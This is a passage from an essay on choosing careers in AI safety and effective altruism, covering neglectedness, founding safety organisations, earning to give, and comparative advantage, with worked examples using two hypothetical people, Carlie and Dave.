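Returns can also keep growing well beyond the early years. Feng, writing on the EA Forum, gives solar power as an example. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment makes panels cheaper and encourages people to build the storage and power lines that make every other panel more useful. A donor who avoided solar because it was crowded would overlook these effects. But falling prices also attract companies that need no donations, so the example is better evidence against using neglectedness mechanically than for donating to solar.

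Beginners in empty fields also have few ways to learn whether their work is any good. A fellow at MATS gets weekly feedback from an experienced researcher on their latest experiment, while someone working alone on a new problem may go two years with nobody competent to point out an obvious mistake. Experienced researchers can catch more of their own mistakes, so neglected problems probably suit mid-career researchers better than new graduates.

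Choosing unpopular work can become a fashion too. 80,000 Hours says its list has to look unusual, because problems that seemed like common sense would already have more attention. It also asks which "even weirder" problems might now be where AI safety was in 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The question is reasonable, but thousands of people read the answer. If 20 people work on digital minds and 80 more join after reading one popular article, the value of the next arrival falls by four-fifths. Friends who admire whoever finds the strangest cause also put pressure on each other, and a student who feels that pressure may be no more independent than one who follows their housemates into interpretability.

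### Starting an organisation

Founders do not compete for existing jobs, and they may create jobs for others. Ryan Kidd of MATS, himself a founder, argues that AI safety undervalues them. He thinks status, pay and access to the best offices go mostly to researchers, so ambitious people choose research. He also suspects that people who worry about catastrophe tend to be sceptical and cautious, which makes them less likely to start companies. Funders have sometimes deliberately held back new organisations for fear of growing too fast.

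Kidd would like the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years. He estimates that it is growing 25% a year, which would make it only about six times larger in that time. Growing tenfold would take about 33% a year, and Kidd doubts that existing organisations can manage that by hiring alone.

Critics replied that large organisations, including AI companies, can already take on many people, so someone who only wants the field to grow could join one of those. They saw more value in founding an organisation that does something nobody else does. By that standard, a fifth company testing AI models or a fourth interpretability laboratory adds much less than the first did.

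The shortage of supervisors also limits what founders can add. Suppose a new laboratory opens with two senior researchers and six juniors. If both seniors came from other safety organisations, where each supervised three juniors, the field has gained no extra capacity. If they came from a university department where they did unrelated work, the field has gained eight people. A founder who can recruit from outside the field, or manage well enough that each senior researcher can supervise more people, therefore adds much more than one who can only raise money.

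The most common objection to encouraging people to found safety organisations is about junior people. Founders constantly have to decide what is worth doing, usually without a mentor, and a safety organisation can keep winning grants even if its work makes nobody safer. One experienced critic would generally recommend founding only to people who have already worked in the field, and could think of no successful safety organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo Research had one when it started, so there may be exceptions.

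Work that influences many people can also do harm on a larger scale. Someone who helped run recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the workshops' clearest effect was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The organiser thought the workshops had probably done good, and one case doesn't show that they did harm overall, but it does show why a founder needs good judgement about the problem as well as energy.

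A junior person who is good at building organisations could join an experienced researcher as a co-founder, or first run operations at a young organisation for two years. The incubators Kidd proposes would also help, as would his proposed network where founders can get advice.

### Paying for somebody else's work

Earning to give also leaves existing posts to other people. It does more good than direct work if the donation pays for enough extra work by someone better placed to do it. Suppose an engineer could donate $50,000 a year, and a research post costs $150,000. The donation pays for a third of the post, so the person in it has to be more than three times as productive as the engineer would be. If other donors would have given half of the $50,000 anyway, that person has to be more than six times as productive.

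The engineer should compare this with what they would add by taking a job themselves. If an almost equally good runner-up would otherwise get the job, the engineer might add only a quarter of what they appear to. In that case, paying for a third of an extra post adds more, even if the person in it is slightly less productive than the engineer.

This reasoning assumes that money limits how many people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with two types of people, 30 Carlies and 30 Daves. Each person who works directly on the problem costs $2.

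| Type of person | Value of direct work | Donation if earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn to give, they donate $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies and produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, they donate $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn the money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much.

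Now suppose a foundation offers to pay everybody. If all 60 people work directly, they produce 120 units. A Dave who works directly adds 1 unit, while one who keeps earning to give adds nothing, because nobody needs his $2. If organisations run out of supervisors and can't take the Daves, neither the Daves' money nor their labour is much use on this problem, and they should look at another one.

Experienced people are now scarcer than money in AI safety, so an extra dollar to a well-known safety organisation probably buys less additional work than it did ten years ago. Donors can do better by funding work that large funders won't support, such as criticism of those funders or the companies close to them. More than half of the expected money comes from one funder, so its blind spots affect the whole field.

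Someone who earns to give can also choose a different problem without changing jobs. MacKinlay's Alice would stop donating $18,000 a year if she moved into AI safety. That money could save about six children's lives a year, or it could fund work on animals or digital minds, where budgets are smaller. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds* describes the areas Coefficient Giving was leaving, including digital minds and wild animals, as especially promising for other donors.

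80,000 Hours suggests that applicants find out what an organisation is short of by asking whether it would rather hire them or receive a donation of a certain size every year. If the organisation would rather have the applicant than $300,000 a year, and the applicant could donate only $50,000 a year, the applicant should probably take the job. The answer will be rough, and some employers will be too polite to name a low figure.

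### When a group chooses together

People who share an aim and talk to each other can do better by dividing the work than by each picking their own best option. In another of 80,000 Hours' examples, an organisation needs exactly one researcher and one person for outreach.

| Person | Value in research | Value in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Carlie and Dave are both better at outreach than at research, and Carlie is better than Dave at both. If Carlie does research and Dave does outreach, they produce 6 units. If they swap, they produce 8. Dave should therefore do research, even though Carlie would do it better. Research is his comparative advantage because moving him there from outreach loses only 3 units, while moving Carlie loses 5.

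In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. Todd seemed likely to run it better, and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. They knew each other and could each respond to what the other did.

Few career choices are so simple, because nobody can list all the ways to match thousands of people with hundreds of jobs. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* points out that people also need to know the demand for each kind of work, and concludes that the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps. For instance, a brilliant philosopher in effective altruism may have a weaker case for doing philosophy there than elsewhere, because the movement already has many good philosophers and only a few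 posts for them. They could be more useful running an office, if they are also fairly good at that.

80,000 Hours advises people to start with the option where they would do the most good on their own, and to adjust it only if they have good evidence about the others. A doctor who thinks AI is slightly more pressing than pandemics might reasonably work on pandemics, because most people around them trained in computer science and couldn't do the medical work. Greg Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of catastrophic biological risks, studied medicine and chose that field partly for this reason.

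The adjustment makes sense only if other people respond. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him, because the organisation needs only one person for it. She should do research instead, which adds 2 units, even though they would have done more good with their roles swapped.
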